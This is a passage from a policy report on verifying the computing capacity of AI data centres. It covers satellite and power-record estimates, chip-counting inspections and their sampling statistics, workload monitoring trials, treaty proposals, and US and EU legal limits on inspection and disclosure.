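In Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Cottier and Bye estimate the IT power of the three working buildings at 170 megawatts, assuming that about 76% of the racks were in use, the reported rate for the surrounding district. They then use estimates of Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months for installation, to estimate that the racks held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C is roughly three-quarters as fast as an H100, so the total comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

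Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much as Horinger, or 1.13 million. If that figure is right, the confidence interval for Horinger runs from 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. The table shows how the 7% would change if one or more assumptions were wrong. The H100 row assumes 1.2 kilowatts per chip. The Blackwell rows assume 100 kilowatts per 72-chip rack, which is too low, so they give a maximum. All three rows add 14% for the site's other IT equipment.

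| Assumption | Horinger as a share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate | 7% |
| Every rack in use | 9% |
| Twice as much power as estimated | 14% |
| Nvidia H100s instead of Huawei chips | 11% |
| Nvidia Blackwell chips instead of Huawei chips | At most 24% |
| Blackwell chips and twice as much power | At most 47% |

Horinger could therefore have two or three times the estimated share, but only several large errors in the same direction would bring it close to Colossus 2. To fill it with Blackwell chips, Huawei would have had to smuggle about 100,000 of them into its own flagship site. The estimate of 105,000 910Cs is easier to believe, since that would be only about 11% of those Huawei had sold.

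The true share could also be lower. Cottier and Bye think the campus serves a variety of customers. If half its power went to ordinary servers, Horinger would have less than 4% of Colossus 2's capacity.

The figure for Colossus 2 is probably more reliable, because its chip types and numbers are public, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, a repost of an Epoch AI analysis from June. But SpaceX declared those numbers itself. If it had only half the chips it disclosed, Horinger's share would double to 14%.

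The comparison is between two sites, not two countries. Cottier and Bye expect two other Chinese data centres, at Ulanqab and Wuhu, to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

### Heat, electricity and paper records

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect forbidden data centres or training runs. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. Two depend on chips built to report their location or forbidden uses. A government could use the other five without the suspected country's consent: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.

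Wasil and colleagues consider thermal images particularly promising for finding concealed sites, because heat is hard to mask. For known sites, Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell whether a data centre is operating and what type of cooling it has. But a thermal image doesn't show which machines produce the heat, and 10 megawatts of bitcoin miners would give off as much as 10 megawatts of H100s.

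A utility's electricity meter is far more precise than a count of fans. Wasil and colleagues suggest converting the energy that reaches a site into an approximate number of computing operations, much as economists have used electricity consumption to question China's growth figures. They call the method "unproven in practice" and expect rough measurements to reveal only large violations. A domestic regulator could ask the utility for its records, while a foreign government might have to steal them.

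Grid records are also becoming less complete. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas plants that would supply data centres directly, and a grid operator might have no record of that electricity. Epoch AI expects almost all such sites to connect to the grid eventually, but an authority that waited for the connection could miss their first years of operation. Gas turbines are visible from above, however, and in the United States they need an air-quality permit.

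Backup diesel generators usually need an air-quality permit, and the application typically lists their number and power capacity. Their combined capacity used to be a good guide to a site's peak demand, but the largest AI data centres increasingly have much less backup power than they use. Permits also describe plans, which may change. For example, Microsoft paused construction of Fairwater's second phase in January 2025, so an estimate based on the original plans would have been too high. Many countries do not publish such documents online.

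Permits are most useful alongside images. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio is a mix of weatherproof tents, colocation halls and Meta's own buildings. beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that it estimated the site's capacity by combining land-use maps, gas-turbine permits and pictures of the cooling equipment.

Wasil and colleagues would treat it as a sign of a violation if customs data showed that a country had imported far more AI chips than its declared data centres could hold. This method could work well for a country that imports nearly all its AI chips. It would have missed Horinger, because Huawei is a domestic supplier. It also gives only a national total, so it can't show where the chips are.

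Nvidia has disclosed in its filings that its four or five largest customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) for estimating chip ownership divides that revenue among the big cloud companies using analysts' estimates, then adjusts the result to fit their capital spending. The totals are for companies rather than sites, but an authority can compare them with the capacity of each company's known sites. If a company seems to have bought 500,000 chips and its known sites could hold only 300,000, the authority should ask where the rest are. Banks could also report unusual purchases of AI hardware, although a buyer could split its orders among shell companies.

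### Finding a site that nobody declared

An analyst checking a declared site knows where to look and has a figure to test, but finding an undeclared one may require searching a whole country for a building that its owner has tried to disguise.

Even finding data centres that aren't secret depends heavily on tips. Epoch AI found an Amazon data centre in Mississippi after reading that the company was building in Madison County. Its analysts looked for freshly cleared land there, then compared the new buildings with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is probably not hidden. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites, and acknowledges that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing capacity.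 An analyst looking for a secret site would have to distinguish it from all these unlisted ones.

Some buildings are hard to assess even when nobody is hiding anything. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. In a colocation hall, the same chillers may serve an AI company and a bank, so it is hard to estimate either tenant's computing capacity from the chillers' size. A converted factory or power station may already have a large grid connection and cooling towers, so less new construction is visible in satellite images.

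Wasil and colleagues suggest that a government could try to hide a data centre by building it underground, releasing its heat into a large body of water, or putting the computers inside a power plant. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images, news reports and information from suppliers as supplements to stronger methods.

These sources can still make hiding a data centre more expensive and more likely to fail. Baker and colleagues point out that few companies have built data centres underwater, so a government that wanted one would probably have to hire one of those companies, and its staff might talk. Wasil and colleagues favour paying whistleblowers, and cite three who received $83 million for exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money. A similar reward could persuade an engineer to report having installed chillers in a supposed warehouse.

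### Many small sites

A developer may not need one large building. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data*, reports that the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect sites in different regions. The companies have commercial reasons for this, but the same technology would help someone avoid detection.

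Scher and Thiergart imagine 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres. Each would hold 5,000 chips and need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. When they wrote in 2024, about 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts, so 5,000 chips could fit inside an existing data centre without a new power line. They think a government determined to break an agreement could afford this even if splitting the work made it 30% more expensive. Newer chips make such sites harder to detect from outside, because the computing power of 5,000 H100s now takes only about 570 Rubin GPUs and 2 megawatts or less.

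Scher and Thiergart, who prefer tracking chips, argue that a rule requiring countries to declare every data centre above, say, 5 megawatts would mostly capture sites with no AI chips, including some that run classified government networks. Inspectors would face political resistance at those sites and find nothing relevant. Baker and colleagues also prefer to account for AI chips rather than electricity, which has far more uses.

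The case for tracking chips is strongest against a hostile government. Scher and Thiergart accept that monitoring data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, but for an international agreement they recommend tracking chips as well. Investigators could also use images of new construction to find chips that had escaped the tracking system.

### What outside evidence could reveal about 10,000 chips

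Suppose the operator of the hypothetical site truthfully declares 10,000 H100s, and an analyst correctly assumes the chip type. With the margin of error that Epoch AI gives, the analyst's estimate should fall between about 7,100 and 14,000 chips 80% of the time, so an estimate of 14,000 would be weak grounds for accusing the operator of underreporting. If overestimates and underestimates are equally likely, the site would have to hold about 20,000 chips, twice the declared number, for the estimate to exceed 14,000 nine times out of ten.

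The real margin of error is probably wider, because Epoch AI mostly studies much larger sites. A single cooling tower at the Google building in Omaha can remove about 30 megawatts of heat, more than twice what this entire site produces. This site has relatively few cooling units, so one mistake would affect the estimate much more. An image would be even less useful if the operator had sent 4,000 of its chips abroad, because the chillers would presumably still be on the roof.

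The authority could make a better estimate with the utility's records. At full power, the declared 10,000 chips should draw about 12 megawatts, and 14,000 would draw about 17. The main difficulty is accounting for the power used for cooling and other overheads. A site with 10,000 chips and a ratio of total power to computing power of 1.4 would use as much electricity as one with about 11,700 chips and a ratio of 1.2. Unless the authority knew the site's actual ratio, it probably couldn't detect fewer than about 2,000 extra H100s. The operator could hide more by running its chips below full power, because 14,000 chips at around 70% power use about as much electricity as 10,000 at full power.

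The electricity records would be less useful if the extra chips were a newer model. Adding 500 Rubin GPUs would increase the site's computing capacity by 44% but draw less than 2 megawatts, which is within the uncertainty about overheads. Adding 86, which is enough to exceed the US threshold for remote access, would raise the site's power use by only about 2%.

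## What could inspectors confirm inside the building?

At the 10,000-chip site, outside evidence could miss 2,000 extra H100s or several hundred newer chips. Inspectors with a legal right to enter can do much better because they can count the chips. Existing methods let them check the site's capacity (which chips are there and how fast they could run) fairly well, but its use (what the chips actually compute) is much harder to check.

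### An inspection from floor plan to cables

Inspectors need documents before they arrive. Avellar would have the operator supply the export licence, a list of serial numbers, a rack map, delivery records and the names of everyone who will accompany the inspectors. Without a list to check against, inspectors could tell only whether the building holds roughly the right number of chips.

Inspectors first compare the floor plans with the building. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, does this to check nuclear sites for hidden rooms and pipes, and Baker and colleagues suggest similar checks for data centres, including visits during construction. Another 4,000 H100s would fill about 125 racks, which would be hard to hide from inspectors who measure the rooms. But the 86 Rubin GPUs needed to exceed the US threshold for remote access would fit in two racks.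 Inspectors should therefore also trace where the power cables and coolant pipes lead.

Next, the inspectors count the racks. With four chips to a server and eight servers to a rack, 10,000 H100s need 313 racks. A rack could be half empty, so the inspectors open a random sample of servers, read the chips' serial numbers and check them against the operator's list.

A serial number doesn't prove that a server is genuine, because it may be just a sticker. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar, the indictment describes non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, in place of servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. Avellar recommends checking the identity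 of the company's representatives, examining labels for tampering and confirming that the equipment works. A signed reply from a chip that the inspectors have just seen switched on would be stronger evidence than any label.

The network cables show which chips can work together. If an operator says two halls are not linked, inspectors should find no fast connection between them, and any fibre that leaves a hall should lead to declared equipment. An operator can disable a cable in software and re-enable it later, so inspectors should record all cables, even those not in use.

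Before leaving, the inspectors photograph what they checked, with the time and location. Their report lists the serial numbers, any discrepancies and the operator's explanations.

### How many chips to check

Suppose 200 of the 10,000 chips, or 2%, are missing. Each random pick has a 98% chance of landing on a chip that is present, so the probability of finding at least one gap is:

Probability = 1 − (1 − share missing)<sup>sample size</sup>

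For a sample of 150, that is 1 − 0.98<sup>150</sup>, or about 95%. The table shows the larger samples needed for smaller gaps. Its figures are slightly lower than the formula gives, because inspectors would not check the same chip twice.

| Chips missing | Share of the site | Sample for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 758 | 7.6% | 38 |
| 200 | 2% | 148 |
| 100 | 1% | 294 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 581 |
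| 10 | 0.1% | 2,588 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 9,500 |

The number of chips inspectors need to check depends mainly on the share missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. If 2% of 100,000 chips were missing, 150 checks would still be enough. A small sample can therefore detect large-scale diversion, but it would probably miss petty theft. Even if all 150 sampled chips are present, almost 200 H100s could be missing, with a combined TPP of about 3 million, or a quarter of the US remote-access threshold.

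Inspectors could save time by opening 38 servers and reading all four chips in each (152 chips in total). But if the operator had removed 50 whole servers, the inspectors would have only about a 54% chance of picking one of them. They would have to check 144 different servers to get back to 95%.

The calculation also fails if the operator can influence which servers are checked. The 50 missing servers would leave gaps in only seven racks. If the operator closed those seven for "maintenance", inspectors could check all the remaining racks and find nothing wrong. With a week's notice, the operator could borrow 200 chips from another site. The inspectors should take a copy of the inventory before the visit, draw the sample after they arrive, and walk to each server themselves. They should also look inside any rack that the operator wants to exclude.

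Inspectors can't find undeclared chips by sampling from the operator's list. They have to choose rack positions at random and check whether the chips there are on the list. If the operator declared 10,000 chips but the hall held 14,000, all in racks that the inspectors could reach, ten random picks would have about a 97% chance of including at least one undeclared chip. They would have no chance if the 4,000 undeclared chips were in a room that the inspectors didn't know about.

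A chip may also be missing because it is away for repair. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, where about 0.45% were replaced each year. At that rate, the 10,000-chip site would replace 45 a year. If each repair took a month, about four chips would be away at any time, and a sample of 150 would include one of them on roughly 6% of visits. Inspectors should ask for the repair records before accusing anyone.

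### Between visits

A count is valid only for the day of the visit. To keep it valid for longer, inspectors could put numbered seals on the servers and install cameras, each within view of another so that any tampering would be filmed. Avellar also suggests a laser system from nuclear verification that detects movement around guarded items. A forger would then have to fake the laser readings as well as the video.

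Inspectors could also guard the exits. Under the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. But a technician could carry a chip out in a rucksack, so inspectors at a data centre would have to search people as well as trucks, and check every faulty board that left for repair.

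Avellar's most original suggestion is for BIS to pick serial numbers at random from a registry and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate for inspection. A chip that had gone to China would be hard to return in time.

Avellar expects these requests to add only a small fraction to the number of chips that data centres already replace. That is doubtful for a single site, where a sample of 150 would be more than three times a year's normal replacements, but more plausible across a whole country. If 2% of all the controlled chips in Malaysia were missing, 150 requests spread across every owner would probably reveal it, though inspectors would learn little about any one data centre.

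### Testing the chips' speed

A benchmark is a test program that does a known amount of arithmetic. For example, multiplying two square tables of numbers, each with 100,000 rows and columns, takes about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations. At their peak 8-bit speeds, an H100 would need one second and a Rubin GPU about a ninth of that, though both would take longer in practice.

If a supposed H100 finishes the test calculation in a fifth of a second, it is too fast to be an H100, and the operator has declared the wrong chip. The inspectors would have to supply new input numbers, check part of the answer and make sure that no other machine did any of the work. A slow result is weaker evidence, because an operator can slow a chip down. *Green500* (2026), which describes one cluster's entry in a ranking of energy-efficient supercomputers, reports tests with the H100s limited to 350, 500 and 700 watts.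 An operator hiding capacity could apply the lowest limit before a visit, so inspectors should set the limit themselves and watch the power meter during the test.

That cluster has 84 servers with four H100s each, the same arrangement as at the hypothetical site. Its power is measured well, with meters that record each rack's power every second. The ranking defines three levels of measurement quality, based on factors such as the meters' accuracy and how much of the machine they cover. But the cluster's operators wanted a good score and had no reason to hide machines. An inspector would need to install or test the meters and look for power cables that bypass them.

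Rack meters exclude the power used by the site's chillers, which a utility's meter includes. They work less well in halls that mix old and new chips, or AI and ordinary chips, where Scher and Thiergart warn that it is difficult to compare expected and actual power.

Inspectors should run the benchmark on all the chips at once, so that no chip can be counted twice. Even then, the measured speed won't give an exact count. Baker and colleagues note that Meta's training speed varied by 1 to 2% with the time of day, so inspectors could mistake the loss of 200 chips for normal variation. Baker and colleagues also suggest comparing the chips with reference models whose performance is already known, in case the manufacturer is helping the operator to mislead inspectors.

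### Accounting for what the chips did

Some rules limit what an operator may do with its chips, for example by banning training runs above a certain size. To check such a rule, an inspector has to account for the chips' time. Baker and colleagues set out one method:

Chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. Suppose the 10,000 H100s run for 90 days, for a total of 21.6 million chip-hours, and the operator declares a single training run of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations at 16 bits. At 40% utilisation, that run would have used 14 million chip-hours, leaving 7.6 million that could have gone into secret work. At 26%, it would have used all 21.6 million.

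The answer therefore depends on utilisation, which is very hard to determine. Baker and colleagues put it anywhere from under 1% to about 90%, depending on the job and the hardware. They would assume the operator is efficient, so that it can't pass off secret work as waste. An honest but inefficient operator would then fail the check, so they suggest offering it technical help.

The operator's own dashboard may not show inspectors how much of each chip is in use. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of a university's GPU cluster, found that Nvidia's standard utilisation figure can read 100% when a job is using only one of a chip's 108 processing units.

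Inspectors can narrow the uncertainty with network taps, devices that copy or record the data passing through a cable. Heavy traffic between servers that are supposedly answering separate users' questions could be a sign of training, and the operator would need to explain it. Taps reveal little if the traffic is encrypted and the operator keeps the key. Baker and colleagues add that taps between individual chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of the surrounding hardware.

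*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes a way to check traffic without revealing the operator's secrets. The taps would give inspectors only a short digital fingerprint of each piece of traffic, while the operator stored the data itself. Inspectors could later pick some fingerprints at random, and the operator would have to enter the matching data into a sealed computer system that reported only whether the data complied with the rules.

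Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do, without needing to know which programs they run. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside. The 10,000-chip site would have about 78 such groups. Each group could still run a model that answers text questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could confirm the arrangement by checking the cables and network equipment, and cameras could show whether anyone changed it. However, the slow links might also prevent lawful work with images or video.

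Electrical current can also reveal what a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current over 23.4 hours of work. A program learned the current pattern of the declared work, which was answering queries and sitting idle, and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the queries, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

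This is probably the most encouraging trial so far, but it covered only one chip and a tiny model. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. The operator could also corrupt the recording from which the program learns. When Kimpson added 18 five-second snippets of training to the 340 used to set the alarm, the program missed all the hidden training in one of the tests and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to supervise that first recording closely, then occasionally run some training themselves to test the alarm. Even a perfect alarm could not detect training on chips without a probe.

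### What the main proposals assume

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features built into chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to work without the others, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat all of them. They think the three that rely on people could start soonest, although nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose its staff carefully. The three technical layers could probably be bypassed until researchers make substantial progress.

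In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues make deliberately pessimistic assumptions: developers can train a model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, better algorithms quickly increase what a given number of chips can do, and armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that an agreement would still have to cover. Under these assumptions, they judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. States would need to install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and build a shared data centre that both sides had checked.

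Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about simple methods. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. In 2024 they estimated that inspectors could be ready in less than a year to count and identify chips, and in less than two years to monitor a site's entrances. They estimated that sensors that record what chips are doing would take one to three years to get ready, and that the ability to re-run part of the declared work on a trusted computer, to see whether the results match, would take one to five.

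MIRI's later proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is much stricter. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and two Rubin GPUs would exceed the limit if equivalence were measured by peak speed.

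| Proposal | Sites covered | Role of inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Thousands of chips, used for months | Check samples of chips and the monitoring devices |
| Harack and colleagues | Small data centres as well as large ones | Mostly support verification hardware |
| Scher and Thiergart | Possibly sites with about 5,000 chips | Count chips and monitor sites until better hardware exists |
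| Scher and colleagues | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Initially, continuous physical access |

The proposals differ less on readiness than they seem to, because Scher and Thiergart's shortest estimates are for counting and guarding chips, while Harack and colleagues' "not today" is about the rules on what chips compute. A government that only wants to confirm an operator's declared capacity can reasonably start with the simple methods.

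The main dispute is over scale. Baker and colleagues chose a high threshold partly to avoid intruding on small users and partly because small violations are hard to tell from measurement error. Scher and colleagues accept far more intrusion because they think superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their limits also require more frequent inspections, since the 10,000-chip site could complete a forbidden run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in under six days, based on the estimate by Heim and colleagues used earlier. A monthly inspection might find every chip in place and still miss the run, which is a good reason for Scher and colleagues to want inspectors there all the time.

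### Lessons from nuclear and chemical inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has around 100 inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared 99 inspection and monitoring arrangements from 33 treaties and found that countries nearly always inspect each other under two-party treaties, while treaties with many members use an institution's inspectors about half the time. They propose a new AI inspectorate modelled on the OPCW, particularly on how it involves industry. The inspectorate would continuously monitor electricity, chip exports and cloud use, and send inspectors when something looked wrong.

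They also want unusual readings to trigger inspections automatically, because governments tend not to demand them when the suspect has a powerful ally. The aim is sensible, but Kimpson's false alarms show how easily automatic triggers could overwhelm an inspectorate. It would be better to trigger a visit only when several kinds of evidence agree, such as a high power reading and a mismatch in the sales records.

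*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews 24 of the IAEA's tools. The closest to a chip count is the physical inventory listing, an itemised report of all the nuclear material at a facility. The agency compares it with earlier reports and its own measurements to check whether any material is missing. Krawec suggests a similar hardware inventory for data centres but rates its feasibility as low, because no international body can demand one. It is more feasible for national regulators, since the 2024 US programme for approved data centres already required an inventory every six months.

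Chips are in some ways easier to account for than uranium, because inspectors can count them and each can have a unique identity, whereas nuclear inspectors have to weigh and sample powders and liquids. But unlike a banned chemical, a GPU is not in itself evidence of a violation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same cluster can train medical models and cyberweapons, so inspectors may have to judge what a system can do. AI also changes every 6 to 24 months, while the chemical inspectors' procedures from 1997 still largely work.

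Avellar notes that the IAEA missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s, partly because it concentrated on checking declared facilities. Counting chips at declared data centres would likewise miss any chips held at undeclared sites.

### Trials, staff and costs

Nobody seems to have published a trial in which inspectors counted the chips at a working AI data centre while its operator tried to deceive them. The benchmark and monitoring studies used clusters whose operators cooperated, and Kimpson's simulated cheating involved a single GPU. A government could run a useful trial cheaply by asking a friendly operator to remove 200 chips and hide 100 others, then seeing what inspectors find.

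There is no established staffing figure either. If a pair of inspectors needed ten minutes per chip, a sample of 150 would take them 25 hours, so three pairs could finish in a long day. If each visit took a week, including paperwork, 100 inspectors in teams of six could make about 640 visits a year, enough to visit each of the 96 large sites in Epoch AI's database six times. Permanent monitoring of those sites, with thirty inspectors at each as at Votkinsk, would require 2,880 inspectors, nearly 29 times as many as the OPCW has.

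According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. This pay gap may be less of an obstacle than it looks, because data-centre technicians can count chips and trace cables. An inspectorate would need the senior engineers mainly to judge what the chips were doing.

Cost estimates for equipment are mostly targets. *A system overview* aims for a monitoring system that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Baker and colleagues assume $30,000 per H100, so at a small site with 10,000 chips those limits would be $30 million and $3 million. Avellar calls site visits costly but gives no figure. On the salaries above, 100 inspectors would cost $8 million to $13 million a year before travel, less than 5% of the price of that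 site's chips.

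## Which laws limit disclosure and inspection?

Inspectors can count chips only if they have a legal right to enter the building. Operators may be able to withhold documents or stop an authority from publishing them. The rules differ between countries, so a remedy that works for a domestic regulator may not work abroad.

### Powers to demand data or enter a site

The United States has no general law on inspecting AI data centres, so an agency must rely on powers Congress created for other purposes. The broadest is section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which allows the President to demand reports and inspect records and premises when necessary to administer the Act. President Biden relied on the Act for the abandoned register of computing clusters, and a future president could try again. But the power expires unless Congress keeps renewing the Act, and an operator could argue in court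 that a permanent register of AI computing has too little to do with national defence.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS firmer authority, but only over controlled goods. BIS can demand records, inspect or seize the goods, and check a shipment after delivery. These powers apply to whoever holds a controlled chip. Morrison Foerster explain that the November 2026 rule requires licences for transfers within the five higher-risk countries as well as exports to them. A Malaysian company may therefore need a US licence to sell an H100 to another Malaysian company.

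BIS has much less authority over a data centre in Texas. If the operator buys 10,000 H100s from an American distributor and keeps them there, there is no export licence to which BIS could attach conditions. BIS could investigate if it suspected that the operator planned to ship the chips abroad, but it could not use its export powers to demand routine capacity reports. It may therefore know less about this site than about an identical one in Johor. Congress could fix this with a new law, much as the UK bill would give Ofcom express powers to enter data centres.

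### Inspections without a warrant

Any such law would have to respect the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes against unreasonable searches. Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' details, keep the records for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused risked six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. In *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule 5–4 because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment. The court left the duty to keep records in place.

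Congress could probably make operators keep an inventory of their chips, but an agency could not punish an operator for refusing to hand it over on the spot. The agency could instead issue an administrative subpoena without evidence of a violation, and the operator could challenge it before having to comply.

A subpoena gives the operator warning, and with a week's notice it might be able to borrow 200 chips. A warrant is better for surprise visits because a judge can issue it without telling the company first. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a case about workplace-safety inspections, the Supreme Court accepted that an agency could get a warrant by showing that it had chosen the site under a neutral plan, even if it had no reason to suspect that particular business. A random draw of data centres should qualify.

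Businesses in "closely regulated" industries have less protection from warrantless searches. Constitutional Law Reporter (2015) lists the only four such industries that the Supreme Court has recognised: firearms dealing, liquor sales, mining and automobile junkyards. The court refused to add hotels because nothing inherent in running one poses a comparable risk to public welfare. A government could argue that a site capable of training dangerous models is more like a gun shop than a hotel. But the court called the exception narrow, and many data centres only do low-risk work such as storing company email, so Congress would be unwise to depend on the exception. Inside Privacy's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Ordinance Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records* suggests that the hotel ruling may matter less where national security is involved. That might help in an emergency, but it is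 a weak legal basis for counting chips routinely.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits what a government can force a company to say. In the most relevant recent dispute, business groups challenged two Californian climate laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), a federal appeals court ruled on 9 November 2026 that California could make large companies report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court also found that California probably violated the First Amendment by requiring companies to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, and by requiring them to report their climate-related financial risks. Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, called the ruling a partial victory for the business groups.

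At the January hearing, the judges tested the line between standardised facts and narratives that depend on judgement, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument*. A data-centre declaration should be fairly safe from legal challenge if it asks for the model and number of the operator's chips and its metered power use. A duty to describe the possible dangers of a customer's AI work would be much easier to challenge. A duty to disclose who owns a customer falls somewhere in between, since ownership is a fact but not one about the operator.

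The ruling is preliminary and binds only courts in the western states. An operator would also have a weaker objection to a confidential report, because it would not have to tell the public anything.

### Trade secrets and freedom of information

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An operator's chip count could qualify. Trade secret status doesn't normally excuse a company from answering a regulator, but it affects what the regulator can do with the answer.

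In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. The government might owe a company compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep secret, but it owed nothing for data the company had submitted knowing that officials might disclose it. Before a legislature starts collecting figures, it should therefore decide which ones it will publish.

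The AI developer xAI made a similar argument against a Californian law on training data. Sokhansanj's *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026) explains that developers have had to publish high-level summaries of their data since 1 January 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI’s bid to block California AI training data law* reports that xAI sued three days earlier, arguing partly that the law took its trade secrets without compensation. On 4 March the court refused to suspend the law. According to Chambers and Partners' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the court accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general and abstract. A data-centre operator might do better, because it could identify a specific secret, such as how many Rubin GPUs it had ordered for the next quarter.

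Competitors and journalists can also request an agency's records under the US Freedom of Information Act, which exempts confidential business information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a newspaper requested the amount each shop received in food-stamp payments. The Supreme Court ruled that information is confidential at least when a company keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The company doesn't have to prove that publication would cause substantial competitive harm. A data centre's chip count would fit this test well. The 2018 export-control law also bars the release of licence applications unless the Commerce Secretary decides that release is in the national interest.

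### Secrecy of individual sites in the EU

Article 5(5) of the European Commission's 2024 energy-reporting regulation classes all the figures that operators report for individual sites as commercially confidential under the EU's access-to-information laws, regardless of who requests them.

Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, traced the confidentiality clause to early 2024, when Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE proposed identical wording and the Commission adopted it almost unchanged. The Commission told them that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, an analysis by barristers at Landmark Chambers in London, quotes Microsoft's argument that a site's electricity and data-traffic figures would show competitors where to invest.

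The main legal objection to blanket secrecy comes from the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives people a right to environmental information. Officials can withhold commercial information under the treaty, but they must weigh the harm of disclosure against the public interest. Landmark Chambers notes that the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-266/09 that authorities must weigh these interests for each request. The treaty's compliance committee also found Slovakia in breach after its nuclear authority declared whole categories of information secret. It is hard to see why data centres should have a blanket rule when one was unacceptable for nuclear plants.

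Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. Investigate Europe's *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* reports that members of the European Parliament used the scholars' reasoning in a letter of protest. In September 2026 Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch non-profit newsroom, filed a complaint with the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee, as it explains in *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026). Stanciuc's *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use* (2026) reports that the committee was due to decide in November whether the complaint was admissible. The committee can find a breach and recommend changes, but it can't annul an EU regulation.

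According to Schmidt and Joyner's sources, the Commission argues internally that operators might stop reporting if it published their figures. But only 36% of eligible data centres, about 770, had reported with the secrecy clause in force, and the Commission considered 80% of the data they supplied accurate and reliable. Compliance has been poor even with secrecy, although publication might have made it worse.

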